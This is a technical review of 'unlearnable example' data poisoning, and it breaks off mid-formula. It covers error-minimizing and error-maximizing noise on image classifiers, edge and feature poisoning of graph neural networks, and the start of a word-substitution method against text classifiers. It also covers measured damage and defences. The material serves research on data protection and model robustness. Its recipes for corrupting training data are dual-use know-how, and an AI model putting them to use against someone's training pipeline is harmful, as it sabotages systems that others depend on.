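# Error-minimizing and error-maximizing data poisons beyond image classification

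## How the two poisons work and what they did to image classifiers, 2021–2022

An unlearnable example is an item of training data, such as a photograph, that its owner has altered slightly so that a model trained on it performs badly on unaltered data. The label stays the same, and a person should not notice the change. The idea is a response to web scraping, in which companies collect images in bulk to train models, often without permission. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite a firm that built a commercial face recognition system on more than three billion scraped photographs.

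The technique is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. An unlearnable example is meant to make training itself fail. It is easily confused with two better-known attacks. An adversarial example is an altered input that fools a finished model when it is used, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in the training data that leaves the model working normally until someone shows it the trigger. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, trace the field back to error-minimizing noise, which Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Unlearnable Examples*. Later that year, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, maximized the error instead and reported even worse damage. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of image protection, places error-based optimization in the first of four stages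 of development, but work on other kinds of data still starts from these two methods.

### What the owner can and cannot do

Huang and colleagues assume an owner who has full access to their own data but can alter it only once, before release. The owner has no access to the training run and never sees the rest of the training set. In Fowl and colleagues' version, the owner also knows nothing about the scraper's network or training routine, except that training starts from scratch. The owner therefore computes the alteration on a surrogate model and hopes it also works on whatever model the scraper trains.

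Written out, the owner would like to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{test}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),y)\big], \qquad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $\delta_i$ the alteration and $f_\theta$ a network with weights $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network's prediction gets worse. The right-hand part represents the scraper's training run on altered images, and the left-hand part is the resulting network's error on clean ones. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, because each small change to the alterations would mean working back through an entire training run, so both recipes solve an easier problem instead.

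### Error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues' substitute is a double minimization, usually called min-min:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i).$$

The surrogate's weights and the noise are both optimized to lower the same training loss. The perturbation budget, $\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, means that no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The usual budget is 8/255, or eight levels on the 0-to-255 scale computers use to store colour. Researchers who study adversarial examples treat changes of that size as invisible.

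The procedure alternates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the surrogate (a ResNet-18, a common image network) first takes ten ordinary training steps on the images with their current noise. Then the weights stay fixed while every image's noise takes twenty steps of its own:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'_t),y))\big).$$

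The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. Each step moves the value a fixed amount $\alpha=\epsilon/10$ in the opposite direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any value outside the budget back within it. This is projected gradient descent, a standard tool for making adversarial examples. The two phases repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images. Huang and colleagues deliberately keep the surrogate's training phases short. A surrogate that had already fitted the photographs would presumably leave little loss for the noise to remove.

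Suppose a colour value starts at 120. The budget lets it end anywhere between 112 and 128, and each step moves it by 0.8. If the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter, the first step lowers the value to 119.2. If the gradient's sign never changes, the value reaches 112 after ten steps, and the projection holds it there for the other ten. A change of 0.8 is invisible, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and each step moves all of them in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss changes by an average of 0.0005 per level of each value, one step lowers it by about 3,072 × 0.8 × 0.0005 ≈ 1.2, which is about half the loss of 2.3 that a ten-class classifier gets by guessing.

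That is the sample-wise form, with separate noise for each image. In the class-wise form, all images of a class share one pattern, which the procedure builds up as it passes over them. Huang and colleagues computed this pattern from a fifth of the training images, using about 10% of the computation of an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for the sample-wise form.

### Error-maximizing noise

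Fowl and colleagues begin by training the surrogate on clean images and then freeze it. With its weights fixed at $\theta^*$, they look for the noise that makes it most wrong:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i).$$

In the example above, the minus sign becomes a plus, so the value of 120 moves to 120.8 instead of 119.2, and the procedure has no alternating steps. The results are ordinary adversarial examples, except that the owner publishes them as training data under their original labels. A class-targeted variant lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, which is the same for every image of a given class. For example, all the hens might move towards "ostrich".

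Huang and colleagues had already tried this and dismissed it after their sample-wise error-maximizing noise, made with 20 steps, did not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and also simulated the usual random crops and flips while crafting the noise. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared different step counts. A network trained on the poison kept 61.84% accuracy on clean test images with 10 steps, 11.59% with 100 steps and 8.15% with 250 steps, so the step count seems to account for most of the disagreement. But a stronger attack does not always make a stronger poison. One attack that combined recolouring and warping with added noise fooled trained networks about as often as the 250-step version (91% of the time, averaged over four architectures), yet a network trained on its images kept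 80% accuracy.

### Why opposite aims had the same effect

Oddly, noise that raises the loss and noise that lowers it both ruin training. Huang and colleagues argued that their error-minimizing noise works because it has already brought the error close to zero, leaving the network nothing to correct. That explanation cannot apply to Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise, which starts with a very high loss.

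Yu and colleagues found that both poisons add a shortcut, an easy cue that predicts the label in the altered training data and is absent from clean data. They subtracted the clean images from the altered ones, gave each leftover noise pattern the label of its image, and tested how well a linear model could sort the patterns into classes. The model correctly sorted 100% of the error-minimizing patterns, 91.5% of the untargeted error-maximizing patterns, and 100% of the class-targeted error-maximizing patterns. The same kind of model correctly sorted 49.9% of the clean images. This result corrects Huang and colleagues, who had supposed that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label.

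Error-minimizing noise contains the cue more or less by construction, because any pattern that makes the label easy to predict lowers the loss. With error-maximizing noise, the cue comes from the surrogate's mistakes, which follow a pattern. A dog image pushed towards "cat" gains features that networks associate with cats, but it is still labelled "dog". A new network learns to associate those features with dogs, and then classifies clean images of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by giving each altered image the wrong label that the surrogate assigned to it, and accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The poisoned network fitted 99.99% of the altered images but recognized only 6.16% of the same images without the noise.

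Yu and colleagues showed that noise can act as a shortcut without being optimized. For each class, they drew random points clustered around a different corner of a hypercube, enlarged every coordinate into a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, scaled down the result and added it to the images. This took under three seconds and left a ResNet-18 at 13.54% accuracy. Without the patches, random cropping and flipping during training restored high accuracy. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, have since used a linear surrogate to compute noise in about 40 seconds, which reduced accuracy to 12.87%.

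The shortcut does harm only if the network learns it before learning what the photographs show. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 25 poisons in 2022 and found that those whose training loss fell fastest also had the lowest peak clean test accuracy during training. Error-maximizing noise is less effective by this measure. The network that ended at 8.15% had reached 57.3% around the eighth pass through the data, so a scraper who checked accuracy on clean images and stopped training there would have had a mediocre but working classifier. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, accuracy never exceeded 33.77%.

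The shortcut account has limits. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a linear model could classify only 39.58% of images correctly under a working poison built from autoregressive patterns, a lower accuracy than on clean images. A poison can therefore work through a linear cue but does not need one. They also retrained only the last layer of poisoned networks on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy recovered to 69.99% after error-maximizing noise but only 34.09% after class-wise error-minimizing noise, compared with 35.97% for a network with random, untrained weights. Although the two poisons give similar test scores, networks trained on error-maximizing noise still learn a good deal of useful features.

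### A class-wise pattern that needs no optimization

CUDA, short for Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), is the best-known designed shortcut that does not work by adding noise. It slightly blurs the images in each class with that class's own filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights that replaces each pixel with a mixture of its neighbours. One weight, chosen at random, equals 1, and the others are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. The program rescales each filtered image so that its brightest value is 1, and keeps the random seed as a private key. Processing all of CIFAR-10 takes 10.8 seconds and needs no surrogate model.

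Clean test accuracy fell from 94.66% to 18.48% because the network had learned to recognize the blur filters, and the controls make this explanation convincing. When all ten classes shared a single filter, accuracy stayed at 90.47%, so the blur had not destroyed the content of the pictures. The poisoned network scored 99.91% on test images that carried their own class's filter, but only 2.53% when each class carried another class's filter.

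However, CUDA changes images by more than the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. Liu and colleagues measured an average change of about 21.87/255, and when they clipped CUDA to the usual limit, the network still reached 87.45% accuracy.

### The CIFAR-10 yardstick

The table gives the reference numbers, all for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with every training image altered. Random guessing would score 10%.

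| Alteration | Budget | Clean test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Fowl and colleagues) | 8/255 | 94.56% → 90.52% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise (Huang and colleagues) | 8/255 | 94.77% → 19.93% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise (Huang and colleagues) | 8/255 | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | 4/255 | 94.56% → 40.14% |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | 8/255 | 94.56% → 6.25% |
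| Error-maximizing, class-targeted (Fowl and colleagues) | 8/255 | 94.56% → 7.25% |
| Synthetic patches (Yu and colleagues) | 6/255, root mean square | 94.69% → 13.54% |
| CUDA (Sadasivan and colleagues) | no fixed limit | 94.66% → 18.48% |

The ranking of the two main recipes is unreliable. Sadasivan and colleagues list accuracies of 13.20% for error-minimizing noise and 22.51% for the targeted error-maximizing kind, the reverse of the order above. Liu and colleagues, who used one training routine throughout, got 24.82% and 19.11%. Differences of ten points can come from the training routine alone. Researchers also disagree about whether a poison should make the network guess at random or push accuracy as low as possible. Only researchers with the second goal would count 6.25% as a better result than chance-level accuracy, because a network that is reliably wrong has learned something.

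All these figures depend on coverage, the share of the training set that the owner has altered. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, the network still reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered images added almost nothing, so their owners had partly succeeded, but the scraper still had a good classifier. At 90% coverage, Liu and colleagues measured accuracies between 70% and 82% for eight different poisons. Their explanation is that clean and altered images pull the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so the altered images neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones. Their own measurements support this only from about the tenth pass through the data. Before that, the two directions are often closely aligned.

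Error-minimizing noise is effective when it covers a whole class. When Yu and colleagues put it on every image of one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset, and the trained system recognized 16% of those people's clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The noise can therefore make a person hard for a classifier to recognize, provided that the training set contains no clean pictures of them.

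The most general remedy for a scraper who suspected poison was adversarial training, which adds fresh worst-case noise to each batch so that the network learns to ignore small changes. It brought accuracy back to about 85% on Huang and colleagues' data and 83.01% on Fowl and colleagues', but only 44.40% on CUDA, and it required a lot of computation. Purification, which processes the data before training to remove the alteration, required less. In Liu and colleagues' tests, heavy JPEG compression restored accuracy to 80.94% on error-minimizing data and 83.14% on error-maximizing data, compared with 83.90% on clean images compressed the same way. Converting the images to greyscale completely removed the effect of error-minimizing noise (89.15% accuracy) but did little against error-maximizing noise (19.38%).

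### What the recipes took from images

Much of this worked because the data were images. Gradient steps need values that can change by small amounts. A colour value can move by 0.8 of a level, but a word or a link in a network has no in-between values. Keeping every colour value within 8/255 of the original was also a fair way to make changes hard to notice, although with CUDA's blur the size of a change was already a weaker guide to its visibility. Each image had one label from a short, fixed list, so the shortcut could be tied to a definite label.

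Finally, the networks started from random weights, so they had no prior knowledge to counter the shortcut. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes training from scratch as the predominant test in earlier studies, but people who train on scraped data typically start from a pretrained model. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that such a model can get around the shortcuts and learn from the pictures themselves.

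## Graph neural networks, 2019–2026

Researchers were poisoning graphs two years before anyone proposed error-minimizing noise for images. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as papers linked by citations or atoms linked by bonds. Nodes usually have features, such as a paper's words or an atom's type. A graph neural network (GNN) builds a numerical description of each node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. Poisons are usually tested on the graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines features by taking a weighted average over the neighbours.

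GNNs have three main uses. In node classification, the network trains on one large graph in which only some nodes have labels and predicts the missing labels, such as the topics of papers in a citation graph. In graph classification, each item is a small graph with a single label, such as a molecule labeled by whether it causes mutations. In link prediction, the network estimates whether two nodes are connected.

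The 8/255 limit used for image pixels doesn't apply to edges, because each entry in a graph's adjacency matrix is either 1 (connected) or 0 (not connected). The perturbation budget is instead the number of edges added or removed. For categorical features, such as whether an atom is carbon or nitrogen, it is the number of entries replaced. Only continuous features allow a limit like the one on pixels.

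### The meta-gradient attack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, lowered a GNN's accuracy across a whole graph by changing a few percent of its edges before training. Earlier attacks on node classifiers had aimed at one node at a time. The attacker in this case sees the graph and the training labels but knows nothing about the network that someone will later train. The problem has two levels:

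$$\min_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \qquad \text{s.t.}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

Here $\hat G$ is the altered graph and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs within the budget. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is the network's loss with a minus sign, so minimizing it makes the trained network worse. The attacker doesn't have the labels of the test nodes. In the strongest version of the attack, a model trained on the known labels predicts the missing ones, and the attacker treats those predictions as the true labels.

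Image poisoners avoid this problem because solving it requires differentiating through an entire training run. Zügner and Günnemann solved it approximately by training a surrogate model for 100 steps and differentiating through all of them. This was feasible because the surrogate was tiny, a simplified two-layer GCN with a single weight matrix. The resulting "meta-gradient" estimates, for every pair of nodes, how the loss *after* training would respond to a small change in that pair's entry in the adjacency matrix.

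Since small changes are impossible, the algorithm uses the meta-gradient only to rank whole ones. The score of a pair $(u,v)$ is

$$S(u,v)=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{uv}}\,(1-2a_{uv}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise and $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a missing edge has a gradient of +0.3 and an existing edge one of −0.5. Adding the first should raise the loss by roughly 0.3, and deleting the second should raise it by roughly 0.5, so the deletion wins. The algorithm makes the highest-scoring change, retrains the surrogate from scratch and starts again. It rejects changes that would leave a node with no edges or noticeably alter how many neighbours nodes typically have. On Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, a budget of 5% means 399 rounds, each with about 3.9 million pairs to choose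 from.

At that budget, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer (another citation graph) and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. An attack using a single ordinary gradient, taken after training with the weights held fixed, raised the error on Cora-ML only to 17.2%. Two years later, however, a frozen surrogate was enough for Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise on images. Two versions of the graph attack that needed less computation summed ordinary gradients from every training step, without differentiating through the steps, and came much closer to the full attack, with error rates of 20.7% and 21.8%.

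This was not yet strictly an unlearnable example, because the test nodes belong to the altered graph, so the error rates do not measure accuracy on clean data, and nothing in the objective makes the altered graph easy to fit. Another experiment comes close to the usual test. With 25% of Cora-ML's edges changed, weights from clean training reached 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the altered one, while weights from poisoned training reached only 52% on the clean graph. The harm therefore came mainly from training on the altered graph rather than from making predictions on it.

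Zügner and Günnemann left open why these particular edges do so much harm. About 80% of the changes were additions, mostly between nodes of different classes, which makes sense because a GCN relies on neighbours tending to share a class. However, a baseline that used all the true labels to randomly add edges between classes and delete edges within them raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%.

### How well the attack has held up

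The measured damage varies too much between studies to give a single figure for attacks that change 20% of the edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review with its own experiments, reports that a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 83.10% before the attack to 76.69% with 5% of the edges changed, 65.58% with 10% and 48.66% with 20%. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) ran the meta-gradient attack at 20%, also on Cora, and their GCN still scored 74.60%, a relative drop of 7.92%. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this 26-point gap. For instance, Ma and colleagues chose their networks' settings by grid search, and such settings can affect robustness as well as accuracy.

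The ranking of attacks is more stable. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) compared five poisoning attacks at budgets of 2% to 10% and found the meta-gradient attack among the two most damaging. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) later applied the method to link prediction.

Defences look weaker when attacks are designed specifically for them. In the 2020 review, a filter that deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features kept accuracy on Cora at 64.56% with a quarter of the edges changed, compared with 38.44% for the undefended GCN. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, designed a separate attack for each of seven popular defences, including that filter. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences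 did worse than a plain GCN. The team also replaced the one-edge-at-a-time search with projected gradient descent on the meta-gradient, which often did more damage.

For a data owner, though, the weaker attacks may be more realistic. Mujkanovic and colleagues' attacker knows the defence in full, whereas an owner publishes once and cannot respond to whatever filter a scraper picks afterwards. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) also found that poisoning was generally easier to defend against than changes made after training. Defences cut the average error under Nettack, an attack on individual nodes, from 53.6% to 23.56% when the changes came before training, but only from 49.1% to 32.2% when they came after.

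A scraper who distrusts the edges can also discard them and train an ordinary network on the node features alone. Changes to the edges cannot affect such a network, so its accuracy limits what an edge-only poison can achieve. On Citeseer, the 5% attack had pushed the GCN below this accuracy, so the scraper would have done better to ignore the graph. Better features raise the accuracy of the features-only network. Ma and colleagues replaced simple word counts with features from language models, and a GCN using features from one of them, E5-Large, scored 80.60% on Cora under the 20% attack.

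Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, hold that any provable defence has to beat a network that ignores edges. They divide the edges among many GNNs and let the networks vote, so that adding or deleting one edge can change at most one vote. Each network then has so few edges that, on Cora-ML, the combined networks did worse than the one without edges. Gosch and colleagues fixed this by adding predicted edges to every share, which brought accuracy on the clean graph back to roughly 70–80%. With 800 networks, the guarantee can cover at most 400 changed edges, about 5% of Cora-ML's total, and only for nodes on which all the networks agree. It also depends on neighbours sharing a class, and predicting the extra edges takes too much computation on large graphs.

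### Choosing edges that lower the loss

*Unlearnable Graph* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a two-page conference poster, extended error-minimizing noise to graphs. It applied the min-min objective to graph classification, where each training item is a separate graph and the owner can alter every one.

The surrogate trains on the current graphs as it does with images, but the noise is updated differently. With the weights fixed, the method computes the gradient of the loss for every entry of a graph's adjacency matrix, including pairs with no edge. It selects the $c$ pairs with the largest gradients, where $c$ is the budget. Among these, it deletes existing edges whose gradient is positive and adds missing edges whose gradient is negative. It stops early when no available change would lower the loss. The meta-gradient attack uses the opposite sign and differentiates through training.

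In the poster's headline result, accuracy on COLLAB, a set of 5,000 social-network graphs, fell from 77.33% to 42.47% after changes to at most 5% of the "potential edges", meaning all pairs of nodes, connected or not. In a sparse graph, 5% of all pairs can be more than half the number of real edges, so the poster also caps changes as a share of the existing edges.

The same group's full paper, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), *GraphCloak*, sets both limits explicitly. A graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges may undergo

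$$c=\Big\lfloor \min\big(E/10,\; 0.05\,V^2\big)\Big\rfloor$$

changes. Take a molecule with 18 atoms, about the average in the MUTAG dataset of 188 compounds, and 20 bonds. One tenth of 20 is 2, while 0.05 × 18² is 16.2. The smaller number applies, so the owner may add or remove two bonds. With 19 bonds, rounding down leaves just one. Without the first limit, the owner could have changed 16, which is most of the molecule.

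Eighteen atoms form 153 pairs, so there are only 11,628 ways to choose two pairs to change, and a computer could try them all. By contrast, the owner of a CIFAR-10 image can change all of its colour values at once. Changing two bonds is also not obviously a small alteration, since removing just one already gives a different compound. GraphCloak assesses stealth by comparing edge counts, using anomaly detectors and showing pictures of the graphs, but none of these checks tests whether a molecule still makes chemical sense.

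### GraphCloak's three methods

GraphCloak has one method for each part of a graph that an owner might alter. EMinS changes edges, essentially as in the poster. EMinF changes categorical node features. It treats them as continuous and takes ordinary gradient steps, then turns the results into probabilities and draws a new category for each node until the budget runs out.

SubInj needs no surrogate model. For each class, it generates one small random graph, in which each pair of nodes has a 60% chance of being connected, and writes it over randomly chosen nodes in every training graph of that class. The injected graph is a class-wise shortcut by design, much like CUDA's blur filters.

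Liu and colleagues tested all three on six datasets and four types of GNN. The table gives the GCN's clean test accuracy in percent. "Error-maximizing" refers to edge changes chosen to raise the loss.

| Dataset (classes) | Clean | Random edges | Error-maximizing | EMinS | EMinF | SubInj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (2) | 83.33 | 84.21 | 34.21 | 80.70 | 83.33 | 35.96 |
| ENZYMES (6) | 22.50 | 23.61 | 25.56 | 18.61 | 20.56 | 16.11 |
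| PROTEINS (2) | 71.45 | 68.76 | 70.10 | 66.67 | 68.91 | 40.96 |
| IMDB-BINARY (2) | 78.33 | 73.00 | 72.17 | 69.67 | 68.50 | 61.83 |
| IMDB-MULTI (3) | 57.44 | 54.33 | 53.11 | 51.22 | 42.89 | 41.33 |
| COLLAB (3) | 84.73 | 79.23 | 79.63 | 77.50 | 66.90 | 61.60 |

Error-minimizing edge changes (EMinS) barely work. On COLLAB, they lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.2 points, while random changes lowered it by 5.5. The largest drop from EMinS on that dataset among the four models was GraphSAGE's, from 77.83% to 63.00%, well short of the poster's 42.47%. Error-minimizing feature changes (EMinF) worked better on the social-network datasets, lowering GraphSAGE's accuracy on COLLAB from 77.83% to 30.07%, about the level of guessing. On the molecule and protein datasets, however, they usually had little effect.

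The results on the smaller datasets are hard to interpret. All the MUTAG accuracies fit a test set of 38 molecules, so the 2.6-point difference between "clean" and EMinS is one molecule. Error-maximizing changes gave 34.21%, or 13 out of 38, in all three runs, which suggests that the network put every molecule in the same class. The graph attention network also scored exactly 34.21%, but the other two GNNs, GIN and GraphSAGE, scored 79.82% and 73.68%. On ENZYMES, the GCN trained on clean data scored only about six points above chance, so there was little accuracy for poisoning to remove.

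SubInj was the most effective method overall, but on small molecules it probably had a larger budget. Replacing $n$ nodes can require up to $n^2+n$ changes. A limit of two changes therefore allows a subgraph of only one node, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend five nodes, which can take 30 changes. In their statistics, the average number of edges in MUTAG rises from 9.877 to 11.34, or 15%, although the formula caps changes at 10% of the edges. (The starting figure is odd, because a connected molecule of 18 atoms has at least 17 bonds.) On PROTEINS, the edge count rose by only 4.8% and accuracy still fell by 30 points, so the extra budget cannot fully explain SubInj's effectiveness.

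SubInj was also much faster, taking about 25 minutes to prepare COLLAB, compared with three hours for EMinF and 64 hours for EMinS, which has to consider every pair of nodes. It was the least sensitive to the share of training graphs altered. With 80% of the IMDB-BINARY graphs altered, the GCN scored 63.17%, hardly better than when all of them were. The other two methods weakened sharply once the training set contained some clean graphs, as image poisons do.

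The paper's tests of countermeasures were inconclusive. Adversarial training on MUTAG raised a GIN's accuracy under SubInj from 35.96% to 65.79% but left a GCN at 34.21%. It also reduced GraphSAGE's accuracy on clean data to 34.21%, so the training procedure itself was failing. A GNN that limits the influence of outliers by taking a kind of median over neighbours scored only 38.15% on PROTEINS after SubInj.

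Liu and colleagues also tested whether an owner could block one use of the data and leave others intact. They altered molecules from Tox21, a toxicology dataset, to protect one yes-or-no label, and then trained networks to predict a different one. With SubInj, the GCN's accuracy dropped from 76.00% to 37.00% on the protected label and from 62.33% to 53.00% on the other. The labels were roughly balanced, so guessing would score about 50%, and the poison removed about three quarters of the network's advantage over guessing on the second label. Liu and colleagues still count this as preserved utility because the drop on that label is under ten points.

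### One release for three tasks

Most data owners do not know what a scraper wants to predict. A citation graph can be used to classify papers or to predict citations, and a poison computed for one task may not affect the other. *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) produces a single altered dataset meant to protect against node classification, graph classification and link prediction. It changes node features but not edges or labels. Its surrogate is one GNN with a separate output layer for each task, and the noise has to work for every task that the data support.

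Liu, Zhao and Liu first examined why the earlier graph methods were so erratic and found two faults. One is in the min-min objective itself. When they plotted the noise it produced, the patterns for different classes overlapped, and the damage varied widely between datasets and networks. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that successful image noise is almost perfectly separable by class. Lowering the surrogate's loss on images was enough to produce a clean cue for each class, but on graphs the loss can presumably fall without such a cue because so few changes are possible per graph.

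EMinF's other fault is that its gradient steps improve a continuous approximation of the categorical features, but the final random draw of categories is not guaranteed to improve the objective. On MUTAG, 49.4% of the sampled updates made the objective worse, about the rate expected by chance.

MUGEN's answer to the first fault is to reward class separation directly. For each class $c$, let $\mu_c$ be the average of its noise patterns (or of the network's representations of the altered items) and $s_c$ their average distance from it. With $C$ classes, MUGEN minimizes

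$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSD}}=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\frac{s_c+s_{c'}+\epsilon}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|_2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is low when classes are tight and far apart. Two classes with a spread of 1 each and centres 2 apart score about 1; if the centres move to 8 apart, the score falls to about 0.25. MUGEN adds up this term over the tasks, and can include the ordinary training loss as a secondary term.

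For categorical features, MUGEN replaces the random draw with a search. It uses the gradient to list promising new categories, applies them, computes the true objective and keeps a change only if the objective falls. Text poisoning methods search over words in much the same way. The budget follows GraphCloak's formula but counts the nodes whose category changed. For continuous features, MUGEN caps the change to each value, as image poisoning methods do, and sets the cap at 0.2 standard deviations of that feature.

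The table shows results when the surrogate and the scraper's network are of the same type. Graph and node classification use F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for perfect predictions. Link prediction uses AUC, the chance that a real link gets a higher score than a false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Dataset | GCN, clean → poisoned | Drop across four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
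| Graph classification | MUTAG | 0.883 → 0.660 | 0.223–0.338 |
| Graph classification | ENZYMES | 0.512 → 0.225 | 0.287–0.507 |
| Graph classification | PROTEINS | 0.675 → 0.510 | 0.153–0.279 |
| Node classification | ENZYMES | 0.723 → 0.705 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Node classification | PROTEINS | 0.657 → 0.629 | 0.028–0.203 |
| Node classification | Cora | 0.864 → 0.808 | 0.056–0.080 |
| Node classification | PubMed | 0.901 → 0.661 | 0.195–0.253 |
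| Link prediction | Cora | 0.835 → 0.756 | 0.062–0.143 |
| Link prediction | PubMed | 0.970 → 0.958 | 0.012–0.022 |

MUGEN is a real advance on EMinS and EMinF for graph classification, but it gives little protection against node classification or link prediction. A node classifier for ENZYMES lost only about two points, and a link predictor for PubMed kept an AUC of 0.958. One likely reason is that MUGEN leaves every edge in place, and a link predictor has to learn the edges. On Cora and PubMed it also alters only the nodes in the training portion, so many of a node's neighbours may still have clean features.

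The ablations, in which Liu, Zhao and Liu replaced one component at a time, mostly support the design. On MUTAG, the new category search lowered a GIN's accuracy by 21.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the old random draw. For graph classification on PROTEINS, adding the separation term changed the effect on a GCN's accuracy from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 16.1. But for node classification on PROTEINS, the plain training loss, which omits that term, did more harm to all four networks. With GraphSAGE, the drop was 0.336 without the term and 0.140 with it. The paper's claim that the new objective is stronger on all three datasets compared therefore holds for graph classification but not for every task.

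The noise also generally worked on networks other than the surrogate. On PROTEINS, it reduced accuracy even when the scraper first trained the network without labels, by having it reconstruct hidden features or match altered copies of a graph. Hiding random features, dropping random edges and moderate adversarial training did not restore performance to the clean level. Liu, Zhao and Liu did not test a scraper who discards the features and learns from the edges alone, the reverse of the simplest defence against edge changes. This could be a serious gap for citation graphs, because the untouched edges still connect papers on the same topic.

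## Text classifiers and question answering, 2023

Words, like graph edges, cannot be changed by small amounts. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) adapts error-minimizing noise to text by replacing one word in each training example.

The experiments used three datasets. SST-2 consists of sentences from movie reviews, labeled positive or negative. AG News consists of news articles labeled as world, sports, business, or science and technology. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset without classes. The model gets a passage and a question and has to mark where in the passage the answer starts and ends, so the label is a position.

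### Picking one word

An alteration is a pair $(p,s)$, meaning "put word $s$ at position $p$". The min-min objective is the same as for images, but the inner minimization is a search over these pairs.

The search relies on embeddings. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers (300 of them here), and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers even though it has none with respect to the word. If $e_w$ is the embedding of the current word and $e_s$ that of a replacement, then to first order

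$$\mathcal{L}(e_s)\approx\mathcal{L}(e_w)+(e_s-e_w)^{\top}\nabla_{e_w}\mathcal{L}.$$

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had used this kind of approximation to find phrases that fool finished models. Li and colleagues keep only the part that contains the new word and look for

$$\arg\min_{s}\; e_s^{\top}\nabla_{e_w}\mathcal{L}.$$

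Omitting the old word's term, $e_w^{\top}\nabla_{e_w}\mathcal{L}$, doesn't affect the ranking of candidates at a single position, because the term is the same for all of them, but it can affect the ranking between positions. Suppose the old word scores −0.5 and the best new word −0.6 at one position, and the old word scores +0.4 and the best new word −0.3 at another. Under the full formula, the predicted fall in loss is 0.1 at the first position and 0.7 at the second. The first position still ranks higher by the shortened score, because −0.6 is lower than −0.3. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) restate the score in *TextCloak* with the old word's embedding included.

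One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all $T$ positions in a text. Stacked as rows, they form a matrix $G$ of size $T\times m$, where $m$ is the length of an embedding. The embeddings of all $n$ words in the vocabulary form a matrix $E$ of size $n\times m$. A single multiplication,

$$A=G\,E^{\top},$$

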